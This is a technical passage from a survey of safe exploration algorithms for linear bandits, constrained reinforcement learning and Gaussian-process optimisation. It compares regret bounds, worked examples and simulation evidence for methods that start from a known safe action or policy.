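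The pessimistic cost of x is its estimated cost plus a similar margin. The learner splits x into a part in the direction of x₀ and a part perpendicular to it. Because the cost of x₀ is known, only the perpendicular part needs an estimate and a margin. The safe action x₀ has no perpendicular part, so its pessimistic cost is exactly c₀ and it is always in the certified set.

The optimistic reward is

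⟨θ̂, x⟩ + α · βₜ · w(x), with α = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀),

where θ̂ is the estimate of θ. In each round, LC-LUCB plays the action with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

The factor α makes the margin for rewards wider than a valid confidence set requires. This extra width replaces Safe-LUCB's exploration phase by making the learner favour directions it is still uncertain about, even if it has certified only small steps along them as safe.

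### The line from the safe action to the best one

The proof has to show that the optimistic reward of the action LC-LUCB plays is always at least as high as the true reward of the best safe action x\*. This is immediate if x\* is already certified. Otherwise, the proof uses the last certified point on the line from x₀ to x\*.

Suppose the safe action has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.2. The best safe action has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of exactly 0.2. The learner's margin for the cost of x\* is 0.1, and its estimate happens to be too high by the same amount, so the pessimistic cost is 0.4. Pessimistic cost rises evenly along the line, from 0.1 at x₀ to 0.4 at x\*. It reaches the threshold of 0.2 a third of the way along:

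γ = (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.4 − 0.1) = 1/3.

The true reward there is 0.5 + 0.3/3 = 0.6, 0.2 less than the reward of x\*. With α = 1, the optimistic reward at this point might be no higher than 0.6. The learner could then choose another action with a known reward of 0.7 and have no reason to try this direction again.

A larger α adds at least γ(α − 1) · 0.1 to the optimistic reward at this point. With α = 7, this is 0.2, exactly enough to close the gap. The learner doesn't know that the best reward is 0.8, so it can't calculate this α. It assumes the best reward could be 1, which gives α = 11.

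In general, let C be the margin for the cost of x\*. In the worst case, the pessimistic cost exceeds the true cost by 2C, so

γ ≥ (τ − c₀)/(τ − c₀ + 2C).

The learner falls short of the best reward r\* by (1 − γ)(r\* − r₀), while the wider margin adds at least γ(α − 1)C. The addition is large enough if

(α − 1)(τ − c₀) ≥ 2(r\* − r₀).

C cancels out of this condition, so the same α works in every round. The shortfall and the addition shrink together as the learner collects data.

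This argument works only if every point on the line is an available action. LC-LUCB's regret theorem therefore assumes that the action set is star-convex around x₀, meaning that it contains the straight line from x₀ to each of its points. Any convex set that contains x₀ qualifies, and so does a set of spokes that meet at x₀, though it is usually not convex. A clinic can usually give intermediate doses if two treatments differ only in their doses of the same drugs, but not if one treatment is a tablet and the other is an operation.

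Spokes also make the computation easy. The learner finds the furthest certified point on each spoke and compares the optimistic rewards there and at x₀. It doesn't need to check the points in between, because the optimistic reward is convex and so is highest at one end of a segment. For general action sets, even convex ones, the maximisation in each round can be intractable.

### What a small safety gap costs

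With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of LC-LUCB is at most

(1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)) · β_T · √(2dT · log(1 + TL²/λ)).

Apart from the first factor, this is the usual bound for a linear bandit without a constraint. Since β_T grows roughly as √d, the bound is of order d√T times the first factor. Its dependence on d is better than that of the Safe-LTS bound by a factor of √d.

The first factor depends on the safe action's reward r₀ and its safety gap τ − c₀. With r₀ = 0.5, the factor is 11 at a gap of 0.1 and 101 at a gap of 0.01. A higher reward reduces it, so with r₀ = 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the factor is only 3. A larger ratio (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀) therefore means a harder problem. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but it contradicts the theorem and the rest of the discussion.

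A learner that plays only x₀ loses at most 1 − r₀ per round, so the bound is useful only when it is below (1 − r₀)T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this requires about 48,000 rounds at a gap of 0.1 and about four million at a gap of 0.01, for r₀ = 0.5 and ten dimensions.

If there are several costs, each with its own threshold, the safe action x₀ must satisfy all of them, and the smallest gap between a threshold and the corresponding cost of x₀ replaces τ − c₀ in the bound. A second constraint that x₀ barely meets can therefore make the bound much worse, even if that constraint hardly affects the best action.

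The √T rate does not automatically apply to Safe-LUCB's problem, in which the learner never observes the cost. Pacchiano and colleagues say it applies in special cases, such as when all the action sets are convex and B is the identity matrix.

Some of the cost of a small gap is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, for large enough T, every algorithm has a regret of at least

max{ d√T/(8e²), (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²) }

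on some problem with the given r₀, c₀ and τ. The first term is the usual lower bound for linear bandits. The second does not grow with T, but it increases a hundredfold when the gap shrinks to a tenth. With r₀ = 0.5, it is about 2.4 at a gap of 0.1 and about 240 at a gap of 0.01. With ten dimensions and a gap of 0.01, the second term is the larger one until about two million rounds.

The proof compares two problems that differ only in the cost of one arm. That cost is below the threshold by the gap, τ − c₀, in the first problem and above it by twice the gap in the second. The learner should rely on the known safe arm much more in the second problem, but the two costs differ by only three times the gap, so telling them apart takes a number of noisy readings proportional to 1/(τ − c₀)².

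If the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, the second term grows in proportion to T. For example, with r₀ = 0.5 and a gap of 5/√T, every algorithm has a regret of at least about T/1,050 on some problem. Although the constant is small, learning is impossible in the sense that the average regret per round no longer falls towards zero.

The upper and lower bounds still differ considerably. The ratio multiplies d√T in the upper bound, so a small gap increases the regret however long the run is, whereas the gap appears in the lower bound only in a term that doesn't grow with T. The paper leaves open whether the lower bound's dependence on the squared gap is right.

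The learner can do without knowing r₀ and c₀, but it must still know that x₀ is safe. It first repeats x₀ until it has cautious estimates of 1 − r₀ and τ − c₀, then uses these to set α. From then on, it also has to estimate costs in the direction of x₀. The regret from the initial rounds is at most of order

log(T/δ) · max{ (1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀)², 1/(1 − r₀) }.

Unless r₀ is close to 1, this matches the second term of the lower bound up to constants and the logarithm. That lower bound applies even to a learner that knows c₀, so measuring the safe action's cost adds little to the regret that a small gap already causes.

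### Unrelated arms

Star-convexity excludes the ordinary multi-armed bandit, which has no actions between the safe arm and the other arms. Playing the safe arm gives no information about unrelated arms, so a learner that must satisfy the constraint with high probability can never try an arm whose cost could exceed τ.

Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this by relaxing the constraint. In each round, the learner picks a probability distribution over the arms and draws an arm from it. Only the expected cost of the draw has to be at most τ:

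Σₐ π(a) · c(a) ≤ τ in every round,

where π(a) is the probability of arm a. The learner can shift probability gradually from the safe arm to any other, so there is again a line to move along.

Suppose the safe arm costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 and an untried arm could cost anything up to 1. If the learner plays the untried arm with probability p, the expected cost is at most

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9p.

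This is within the threshold if p ≤ 1/9, so the learner can try the new arm in about one round in nine. If later data lower the upper bound on the arm's cost to 0.4, p can rise to 1/3. Once the bound is 0.2 or less, the learner can play the arm every round.

But each pull of the untried arm may be unsafe. If the arm's cost is really 0.9, the patients who receive it face three times the risk the clinic accepts in the earlier dose example, even though every draw met its limit of 0.2 in expectation. The relaxed constraint is stricter than a cumulative one, because earlier safe rounds don't allow a riskier draw later, but it limits only a patient's expected cost before the arm is drawn.

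A learner may keep choosing unsafe arms even after it knows the costs. Suppose the safe arm has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, and the only other arm has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.6. With τ = 0.2, the best permitted policy plays the second arm with probability 1/5 and earns 0.58 on average. A learner that finds this policy will keep playing the second arm in about one round out of five, even though that arm has three times the permitted cost.

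The algorithm for this setting is OPB (Optimism-Pessimism Bandit). In each round, it solves a linear program that maximises the expected optimistic reward while keeping the expected pessimistic cost at or below τ. The program always has an optimal solution that uses at most two arms, so the learner can find it by checking every arm and every pair of arms. As in LC-LUCB, the margins for rewards are wider than those for costs by the factor 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/(τ − c₀). The regret is of order √(KT) times this factor.

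OPLB (Optimistic-Pessimistic Linear Bandit) does the same for linear bandits. Its action sets can have any shape, because randomising between the safe action and another action provides the line between them. However, its optimisation problem can be intractable even for a set made of a few spokes, which LC-LUCB handles easily. For K unrelated arms, OPLB's regret bound grows with K√T, which is worse than OPB's by a factor of √K.

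Pacchiano and colleagues also treat nonlinear rewards and costs, again only when the constraint must hold in expectation. In a linear problem, the learner can use costs at points near the known safe action x₀ to estimate the cost further along the line from x₀ through those points. If the cost is nonlinear and there are no such intermediate actions, the learner may have no safe way to explore some actions that are in fact safe.

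### What the simulations test

Pacchiano and colleagues compared LC-LUCB with Safe-LTS on sets of spokes in 3, 5 and 10 dimensions, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. LC-LUCB had lower regret in every case and satisfied the constraint. It also had lower regret when the action set was a unit ball in 5 or 10 dimensions and the reward vector, cost vector and threshold were random. They made LC-LUCB tractable there by replacing the ball with spokes in random directions.

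Each comparison averages only ten runs on artificial problems. The safe action is always the zero vector, which has no reward and no cost, so the comparisons don't test whether a rewarding safe action helps as much as the theorem suggests. The unit ball also contains actions with negative rewards and costs, which the theorem excludes.

A simulation of OPB tests the effect of the threshold τ. It has four arms with rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and the first arm is known to be safe. The fourth arm is best whether τ is 0.8 or 0.2, but OPB's regret was higher at 0.2. Part of this increase comes from the algorithm's settings, because its factor for the reward margins rises from 3.25 to 10, so the experiment doesn't show that every algorithm would have as large an increase.

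### Choosing a direction before a distance

*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) avoids using a fixed factor for all reward margins, which is crude because the factor must cover the worst case even where the constraint has little effect. In the paper's setting, the safe action is the zero vector, the action set is star-convex around it, and an action x of length at most 1 is safe if its cost aᵀx is at most b. The learner knows b > 0 and an upper bound Sₐ on the length of the cost vector a, but not a itself. It gets noisy readings of reward and cost.

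If the best safe action has a positive reward, it must lie as far from zero in its direction as the action set and the constraint allow, because otherwise the learner could scale it up and earn more. The learner therefore has to find the best direction and then go as far in it as it safely can.

Their algorithm, ROFUL, handles these two decisions separately. It first finds the action with the highest optimistic reward among all those that might be safe. It then keeps the direction of this action but shortens it until it is certain to be safe. Suppose b = 0.3 and the learner is considering two directions:

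| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per unit of length | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Highest plausible reward per unit of length | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Greatest length that might be safe | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Greatest length that is certainly safe | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Optimistic reward at the length that might be safe | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Optimistic reward at the length that is certainly safe | 0.27 | 0.375 |

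A learner that compares only certified actions, without a wider reward margin, picks B and may never discover that A is better. ROFUL picks A, because 0.54 is more than 0.50, and plays it at length 0.3. It then uses the reading to improve its estimates of the cost and reward in that direction. If A's cost turns out to be high, A's optimistic reward falls and ROFUL switches to B.

At the start, when the estimates are too uncertain to certify many actions as safe, ROFUL can always go as far as b/Sₐ in any direction. It therefore starts with the same knowledge as Safe-LUCB does when B is the identity matrix.

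Hutchinson and colleagues prove that ROFUL's regret is of order d√T/b, ignoring logarithms, which is no better than the order of the bounds for algorithms with a fixed factor. They report that ROFUL outperforms those algorithms on problems where the constraint is less restrictive, which is where a factor set for the worst case is most wasteful.

The theoretical improvement comes when one direction is clearly best. Let Δ now be the difference in reward between the best safe action and the best safe action in any other direction. If Δ is positive, the number of rounds in which ROFUL chooses a wrong direction is at most of order

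d² · log²T/(b²Δ²).

If the learner also knows Δ, it can stop searching for the right direction once it has played one often enough to be sure of it. It then only has to find how far to go in that direction, which is a one-dimensional problem. The regret is then of order d²/Δ + √T, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on b, so the dimension d no longer multiplies √T.

This result can apply to a set of separate spokes, but not to a ball. A ball contains safe actions in slightly different directions with almost the same reward as the best one, so Δ is zero. For finitely many spokes, Hutchinson and colleagues also give an algorithm, Safe-PE, that doesn't need a positive Δ. It works in phases and eliminates directions that the data show to be inferior. Its regret is of order √(dT), which for 100 dimensions is a tenth of d√T.

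## Reinforcement learning with a known safe action or policy, 2021 to 2025

A bandit learner can fall back on its known safe action in any round, because earlier choices don't affect whether that action is safe. In a Markov decision process, an action that is safe in one state may be dangerous in the next, so the learner must know more at the start. From 2021 on, researchers extended the regret bounds for linear bandits to reinforcement learning by giving the learner either a safe action in every state or a policy that is safe over a whole episode.

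An episode is a run of H steps, after which the learner starts again. K is now the number of episodes rather than arms, and T = HK is the total number of steps.

### Limits per step and per episode

Suppose a drone flies missions of three steps. A per-step constraint might limit its battery use to 30% in any step, and a per-episode constraint might limit its expected total use to 90%. The table shows the battery use of three policies, in percent.

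| Policy | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Sprint | 10 | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Gamble | 20 | 20 | 20 or 80, equally likely | 90 |

The steady policy meets both constraints. The sprint uses less energy in total but breaks the per-step limit in step 2. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, argue that per-step limits can be too conservative, since a drone can tolerate a short burst of high consumption but not an empty battery. However, a per-episode limit on the expected total doesn't rule out an empty battery. The gamble meets that limit exactly, yet half of its flights need 120% of the battery.

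A per-episode constraint is still stricter than a cumulative constraint over the whole run, because the policy used in each episode must satisfy it. Energy saved on one flight cannot make up for a wasteful policy on the next.

### SLUCB-QVI

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) studies the per-step constraint, under which the cost at every step must be at most τ, with high probability over the whole run. It assumes a linear MDP, in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear in d known features of each state-action pair. In each state s, the learner knows a safe action and its cost c₀(s), which is below τ, so it doesn't need to test for a way back as SafeMDP does.

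Their algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, does the following in each episode:

1. Working backwards from the last step, it certifies an action if the action's pessimistic cost is at most τ. As in LC-LUCB, the known cost of the safe action covers one direction, and only the rest needs a margin.
2. It gives each certified action an optimistic value, which combines the estimated reward now, the estimated optimistic value of the next state and a margin for uncertainty.
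3. It then runs the episode and takes the certified action with the highest optimistic value at each step.

The optimistic values must account for actions that the learner hasn't certified yet. Suppose the first move leads to state X or state Y. The best safe action in X is worth 0.9, but the learner has certified only actions worth up to 0.3 there. In Y it has certified one worth 0.5. If it valued each state using only certified actions, it would always go to Y and might never collect the data it needs to certify the better action in X.

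SLUCB-QVI prevents this by multiplying the usual margin in state s by

κ(s) = 1 + 2H/(τ − c₀(s)).

In LC-LUCB, the corresponding factor has 1 − r₀ in place of H. The factor is larger here because the learner can lose the reward of all the remaining steps when an action is missing. With ten steps and a safety gap of 0.1, κ(s) is 201. Amani and colleagues prove, by working backwards through the steps, that this factor makes the optimistic value of every state at least its true value under the best safe policy. Their proof, like LC-LUCB's, needs star-convexity, but in every state.

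The regret is of order

κ · √(d³H³T),

ignoring logarithms, where κ is the largest κ(s) in any state at any step. Without κ, this is the bound for LSVI-UCB, the unconstrained algorithm by Jin and others that SLUCB-QVI extends. A single state can determine κ. With H = 10, a gap of 0.3 in every state gives a κ of about 68. If the gap is 0.003 in just one state, κ rises to about 6,700, even if the learner rarely visits that state.

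In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found and repaired an error in the original proof of this bound. The safety argument doesn't depend on the faulty step.

### Randomised actions and Frozen Lake

A robot that can only move left, right, up or down has no actions in between, so its action set isn't star-convex. For such finite sets, Amani and colleagues offer RSLUCB-QVI, a randomised variant of SLUCB-QVI. At every step, like OPB for bandits, it chooses a probability for each action and limits only the expected cost of the draw, so a single draw may be unsafe. Its regret bound has the same order as SLUCB-QVI's and doesn't require star-convexity.

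The researchers tested SLUCB-QVI on artificial problems with five features and three steps per episode, over 10,000 episodes. They compared it with two versions of LSVI-UCB. One was given the costs in advance and earned more reward than SLUCB-QVI, as expected. The other was not given the costs and maximised the reward minus a penalty proportional to the cost. Larger penalties reduced both its violations and its reward, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations. The researchers built the problems to satisfy the linear model and tuned the width of the confidence sets instead of using the theorem's value, so the results are stronger evidence for the method than for its theoretical guarantee.

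They tested the randomised variant on Frozen Lake, a 10 by 10 grid in which the agent must reach a goal without entering a danger cell. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. The limit τ on the probability that a move ends in a danger cell is 0.1. In every cell, the agent knows one move that meets this limit.

The limit is weak for a danger that ends the episode. A move between two danger cells has a cost of exactly 0.1, so it counts as safe, but ten such moves in a row would end in failure about 65% of the time.

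RSLUCB-QVI had success rates and returns similar to those of CISR, a method in which a teacher intervenes to keep the agent safe. Its episodes had 1,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for CISR, and Amani and colleagues conclude that it learns faster. The shorter episodes are only weak evidence of this, because they also gave RSLUCB-QVI a reward of 1 for moving in the direction closest to the goal and 0.01 for any other move, which provided a lot of guidance at every step.

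### States without a safe action

SLUCB-QVI can check each step separately because every state has a safe action. A car already skidding towards a wall may have no safe action. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows for such states. In its model, the cost depends on the state, the action and the next state. An action is unsafe if any possible next state, however unlikely, would break the limit, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are.

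They don't use a linear MDP, because they argue that in such a model the learner could eventually get from any state to any other, so no algorithm could rule out entering an unsafe one. They use a linear mixture model instead, in which the features describe whole transitions. The learner must know three things in advance:

- **A safe subgraph.** This consists of all the states that one safe policy can reach from the starting state, together with its actions there. The learner also knows the cost of one transition at each step.
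- **The possible next states.** For every state and action, the learner knows which states could follow, though not their probabilities.
- **The rewards.** Only the costs and transition probabilities are unknown.

The learner's list of possible next states has to be exactly right. Suppose a fast manoeuvre leads to state B in 999 cases out of 1,000 and to state C in the other, and C has no safe action. If the list left out C, the learner might take the manoeuvre and end up there. If the list included C when the manoeuvre could never lead to it, the learner would never try the manoeuvre, even if it were the best choice, and its regret could grow in proportion to T.

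LSVI-NEW first explores inside the known subgraph. In later episodes it works backwards from the last step and certifies an action only if the action's pessimistic cost is within the limit for every possible next state and each of those states has a certified action. LSVI-NEW therefore requires a safe way to reach the end of the episode, rather than the safe way back that SafeMDP required.

This makes exploration harder. The learner may have established that the best first move has a low cost but still be unable to take it, because it hasn't certified the states that follow. LSVI-NEW therefore adds three bonuses to its optimistic values, one each for uncertainty about the costs of the current transition, later steps and the first step.

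Its regret is of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, ignoring logarithms, with

Δ = τ − (highest known cost in the subgraph) − (spread).

The spread is an upper bound on how much the cost of one action can vary with the next state. Increasing it reduces Δ by as much as an equal increase in the highest known cost. If τ is 0.5, the highest known cost is 0.2 and the spread is 0.1, then Δ is 0.2. With a spread of 0.25, Δ falls to 0.05 and the theorem's bound becomes four times as large. With a spread of 0.3 or more, the theorem doesn't apply.

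Shi and colleagues also prove that, for large enough K, every safe algorithm has a regret of at least

max{ dH√K/(16√2), H/(24Δ²) }

on some problem. They conclude that the dependence on Δ is necessary and that their upper bound is within a factor of H²√d of the lower one. But as with Pacchiano and colleagues' bounds for linear bandits, the slack Δ appears in the lower bound only in a term that doesn't grow with K. For long runs, the two bounds therefore differ by a further factor of 1/Δ.

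The upper bound also requires star-convexity and a smoothness condition on rewards and transitions. Smoothness matters because the learner often has to settle for an action close to the best one, which wouldn't help if a slightly different action could lead to much worse states.

### When an obstacle lies between two safe actions

Obstacles can break star-convexity. In an example from Roknilamouki and colleagues, a car approaches an intersection while another car is coming. The first car can slow down and let the other pass, or accelerate and merge ahead of it. If slowing down is the known safe action, the straight line from it to the fast merge runs through intermediate speeds at which the cars would collide.

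Such a break affects the proof's error bounds as well as the line from the safe action to the best one. SLUCB-QVI estimates the value of each state from the same data that determine its choices, so the bounds must hold for every value function the algorithm might produce. There are infinitely many of these, so the proof approximates them with a finite set. This is manageable in ordinary reinforcement learning because the learner always maximises over the same actions, and a small change in its estimates causes only a small change in the maximum. SLUCB-QVI instead maximises over the certified set, which also changes with the data, and the 2021 proof does not account for that change.

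In a one-dimensional example of the problem from the 2025 paper, an action is a number a from 0 to 1/3 or from 2/3 to 1, and larger numbers are better. In state s, an action is safe if γ · s · a ≤ τ. With τ = 0.3 and s = 1, the best certified action drops from 2/3 to 1/3 when the learner's estimate of γ rises from 0.45 to 0.46. If the actions between 1/3 and 2/3 were also available, it would drop only to about 0.65. The jump occurs at a different γ in each state, so the proof would need at least as many approximations as there are states.

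Under star-convexity, small changes in the cost estimates move the edge of the certified set only slightly. Roknilamouki and colleagues use this to repair the proof. They shift the costs so that the safe action has cost zero, which makes τ the safety gap. The corrected regret is of order

(1 + 1/τ) · √(log(1/τ) · d³H⁴K),

ignoring other logarithms. The new factor is the square root of log(1/τ), which is only about 2.1 at a gap of 0.01. The bound also improves on the original by up to a factor of H, because the extra bonus now depends only on the uncertainty about the cost instead of widening the whole margin for the value.

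For action sets with gaps, the Local Point Assumption replaces star-convexity. First, in every state, every feature vector within ε of the safe action's features must belong to an available action. (The features in a linear MDP lie on a hyperplane, so this applies only within that hyperplane.) Second, if a safe action's cost is within ι of the limit τ, the learner must be able to scale the action back towards the known safe action until its cost is τ − ι. With τ = 0.3 and ι = 0.05, an action with a cost of 0.29 needs a continuous line of milder versions down to a cost of 0.25. An action with a cost of 0.2 can be isolated, so the fast merge can be a separate option.

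Roknilamouki and colleagues acknowledge that the Local Point Assumption isn't always weaker than star-convexity. A set of spokes around the safe action is star-convex, but it doesn't contain a full ball of actions around the safe action.

The NCS-LSVI algorithm spends its first K′ episodes playing random actions at distance ε from the safe action. These actions are guaranteed to be safe because, as with Safe-LUCB's seed set, the length of the cost vector has a known bound, here √d, and the assumption requires ε to be below τ/√d. With four features and τ = 0.3, ε must be less than 0.15. Because costs are linear, measurements close to the safe action in every direction also give information about distant actions, so the learner can certify the fast merge without trying the speeds in between. This depends heavily on the linear model, because a real car's behaviour in gentle manoeuvres may reveal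 little about how it handles hard acceleration.

At the end of the first phase, the learner has enough data to certify every action with a cost below τ − ι, so small changes in its estimates affect only actions near the limit. The second part of the assumption keeps those changes small. From then on, the regret again grows with √K, but each exploratory episode can add as much as H to the regret.

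The first phase can be very long, because the required K′ grows with 1/(ε²ι²). With four features, three steps, ε = 0.1, ι = 0.05, noise of 0.1, a failure probability of 5% and a billion episodes, the theorem requires about 46 million exploratory episodes. In a simulation of the merging car, the regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes with a K′ of only 2,000, and the algorithm never violated its constraint, which was to stay in lane, with any K′ tested. A separate, already trained module blocked every action that would cause a collision, so the experiment treated collision avoidance as prior knowledge.

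### Falling back on a safe policy

When the constraint applies to a whole episode, the learner needs to know a safe policy rather than a safe action in each state. Kitamura and colleagues require the expected total of a safety score to be at least b. The learner knows a policy whose expected total is at least b + ξ, where the slack ξ > 0 serves as the safety gap.

Bura and others introduced DOPE in 2022 for problems with few enough states to list. It belongs to a line of work that includes a 2021 algorithm by Liu and others. According to Kitamura and colleagues, the learner in these methods first plays the safe policy to collect data. It then solves a linear program in each episode to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic safety total is at least b.

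The first phase is necessary because the linear program may have no solution early on. In LC-LUCB, the known safe action always passes the safety test because the learner knows its cost exactly. Here, a policy's pessimistic total cost also depends on unknown transition probabilities, so even the safe policy can fail the test until the learner has enough data. During this phase, the learner earns only the safe policy's reward. After that, its regret is of order √K/ξ, ignoring other factors, but the linear program grows with the number of states and becomes impractical in large problems.

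Kitamura and colleagues' own algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, avoids this by using a linear MDP. They first explain its fallback rule in a bandit problem. If the learner's margin of error for the safe policy is m, the policy's pessimistic score can be up to 2m below its true score. Suppose b = 2 and the safe policy scores 2.4, so ξ = 0.4. With a margin of 0.3, its pessimistic score could be as low as 1.8, which would fail the test. With a margin of 0.2, the pessimistic score is at least 2.0, so the policy is certain to pass. The learner therefore plays the safe policy whenever the margin exceeds ξ/2. This produces more data about that policy, which reduces the margin.

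In the full problem, the learner combines two estimates for each action: an optimistic one of future reward, and a pessimistic one of future safety multiplied by a weight λ. It picks each action with a probability that rises with the combined score, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. In every episode it does one of three things:

- If the policy with the largest allowed λ fails the pessimistic safety test, it plays the known safe policy.
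- If the policy with λ = 0 passes, it plays that one.
- Otherwise, it repeatedly halves the range of λ until it finds a policy that passes with little more caution than necessary.

The computing time doesn't depend on the number of states. According to Kitamura and colleagues, an earlier algorithm for the same model, by Ghosh and others, allowed some violations and needed on the order of K^H computations, where K is the number of episodes and H is the number of steps in each. For 1,000 episodes of ten steps, that is 10³⁰.

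The number of episodes in which the learner falls back on the safe policy is at most of order

(d³H⁴/ξ²) · log(KH/δ).

It grows only logarithmically with K, but halving the slack multiplies it by four. The main term of the regret is of order √(d⁵H⁸K)/ξ. With ten features, ten steps and ξ = 1, this is lower than the largest possible regret only after about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem therefore shows that safe learning is possible in large state spaces, but does not guarantee that it will be fast. Kitamura and colleagues note that all the comparable safe algorithms they list have the factor 1/ξ in front of √K, and that whether this factor is necessary was still an open question in 2025.

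The method assumes a finite set of actions and, for simplicity, known rewards and safety scores, so the learner is uncertain only about where its actions lead. Kitamura and colleagues say that the method extends straightforwardly to unknown scores, and that a learner that doesn't know ξ can estimate it by playing the safe policy for a while.

### Knowing a safe action in every state

In a large state space, a safe action for every state has to come from a rule, such as "brake" or "give no drug". An engineer can check such a rule in all 100 cells of Frozen Lake, but ten variables with ten levels each give ten billion states. A rule that fails in one state in a million would fail in 10,000 of them. The failure probability δ in the theorem doesn't cover mistakes in the rule.

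Amani and colleagues suggest that the safe action could come from a company's current strategy. But that strategy has a track record only in the states it normally visits, and SLUCB-QVI requires the action to be safe in the other states that exploration reaches too. For example, a driver who has always kept to low speeds hasn't shown that the same way of braking is safe at high speed.

It also requires the cost of the safe action in each state. If this is unknown, the learner first repeats the action at least 16 · log(K)/(τ − c₀(s))² times at a given state and step. For 10,000 episodes and a gap τ − c₀(s) of 0.1, that is about 14,700 repetitions. Each episode contains a given step only once, so the learner couldn't complete these measurements for even one state.

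Roknilamouki and colleagues write that a safe algorithm with sublinear regret needs at least one known safe action per state. The argument about the first round supports only the narrower claim that the learner needs one in every state it might enter before its data can certify an action there. Shi and colleagues accordingly require safe actions only in the states that one safe policy can reach. But their learner must know every possible next state for every action, which may be just as hard to establish in a large problem.

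A safe policy for the per-episode constraint is much easier to check. If the safety total of an episode lies between 0 and 10, a standard bound for averages shows that about 600 independent past episodes are enough to estimate the policy's expected total to within 0.5 on the low side, with 95% confidence. This number doesn't depend on how many states there are or on what the policy would do in states it never reaches. The guarantee is weaker, though, because it covers only an average over episodes, as with the drone that runs out of power on half its flights.

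## What a seed cannot reach and the constants it relies on, 2020 to 2026

Knowing one safe policy lets a learner begin but doesn't determine how much it can find from there. In the eight-point example, a SafeOpt learner that started at one end of the line never found the much better action at the other end. The learner also stays safe only if the constants in its calculations, such as the norm bound, are correct. Since 2020, researchers have worked on both problems for methods based on Gaussian processes.

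### A seed large enough to predict everything

SafeOpt's reach depends on its seed because it certifies new actions step by step from old ones. SGP-UCB, the algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020), can certify actions in a safe region that is separate from the seed. It treats reward and safety as two functions, each drawn from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, and needs no Lipschitz constant. Like Safe-LUCB, it plays random actions from the seed set for the first T′ rounds. After that, it certifies any action whose confidence interval for safety lies at or above the threshold h, wherever that action is, and plays the certified action with the highest upper confidence bound on reward.

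For this to work, readings from the seed must be enough to predict safety everywhere. Suppose a clinic knows that a drug's safety is a straight-line function of the dose. Readings at two safe doses then determine the line, and with it the safety of every other dose. If the function could be a parabola, the clinic needs three. In general, it is enough for the seed to contain as many independent actions as the kernel has features, which is 66 for a quadratic function of ten variables. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice for smooth functions, has infinitely many features. With an approximation, the required number for d variables is of order

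(d + log(T/ε))ᵈ.

Given such a seed, the regret is at most

D · T′ + √(C · T · β · γ),

where D is the largest difference in reward between two actions, C depends on the noise, β sets the width of the intervals and γ measures how much T readings can reveal. The learner competes with the best action anywhere whose safety value is at least h + ε, whereas SafeOpt's theorem promises only the best action in its reachable set. The first phase has to last until the learner is sure to certify that action, which takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε².

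The simulations used 100 actions in a disc, 500 rounds, noise of 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Without its constant, the formula for the seed size gives about 164 actions here, more than the 100 available. For a kernel with a variance of 1, the theorem's first phase would last over 70,000 rounds. Amani and colleagues instead ended it once the safe set had not grown for 20 rounds, or after 100 rounds at most. The simulations therefore support the idea of a large seed but don't test the theorem.

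In the experiments, the results depended on the size of the seed. With a small seed, SGP-UCB got stuck and performed poorly. With a medium one, StageOpt did well by comparison. With a large one, SGP-UCB had lower regret than StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt, because neither of those two could reach the best action. A variant of SGP-UCB without the first phase had almost linear regret in every case. The comparison may favour SGP-UCB, since StageOpt and the SafeOpt version had to certify actions with a Lipschitz constant, as their theorems require. In practice, people usually run these two methods with confidence intervals alone, as SGP-UCB does, and the methods might have reached further that way.

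A large seed also takes a lot of effort to establish. A clinic that already knows 66 suitable drug combinations are safe has done much of the work that safe exploration was supposed to do.

### Interrupting an experiment in time

SafeOpt treats an experiment as a single event, in which the learner picks a controller and the result is either safe or unsafe. But a robot's run takes time, and a safe controller can take over if the run is going badly. Baumann and colleagues use this in GoSafe. Their learner may try a policy it hasn't certified, provided that it watches the robot's state and can switch to a backup policy before anything goes wrong. It works in three stages:

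1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. It also starts the robot in other states, to find out which policies are safe from which states. The result is a map of states that each have a backup policy.
3. It tries uncertified policies from states on the map. If the robot reaches the edge of the map, the learner switches to a backup policy for that state. If the run ends without a switch, the policy is safe, and the learner returns to the first stage to explore around it.

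Without the second stage, the map would be small and the learner would interrupt many runs. The learner keeps a list of interrupted policies and may try them again when the map has grown, because they would not necessarily have failed.

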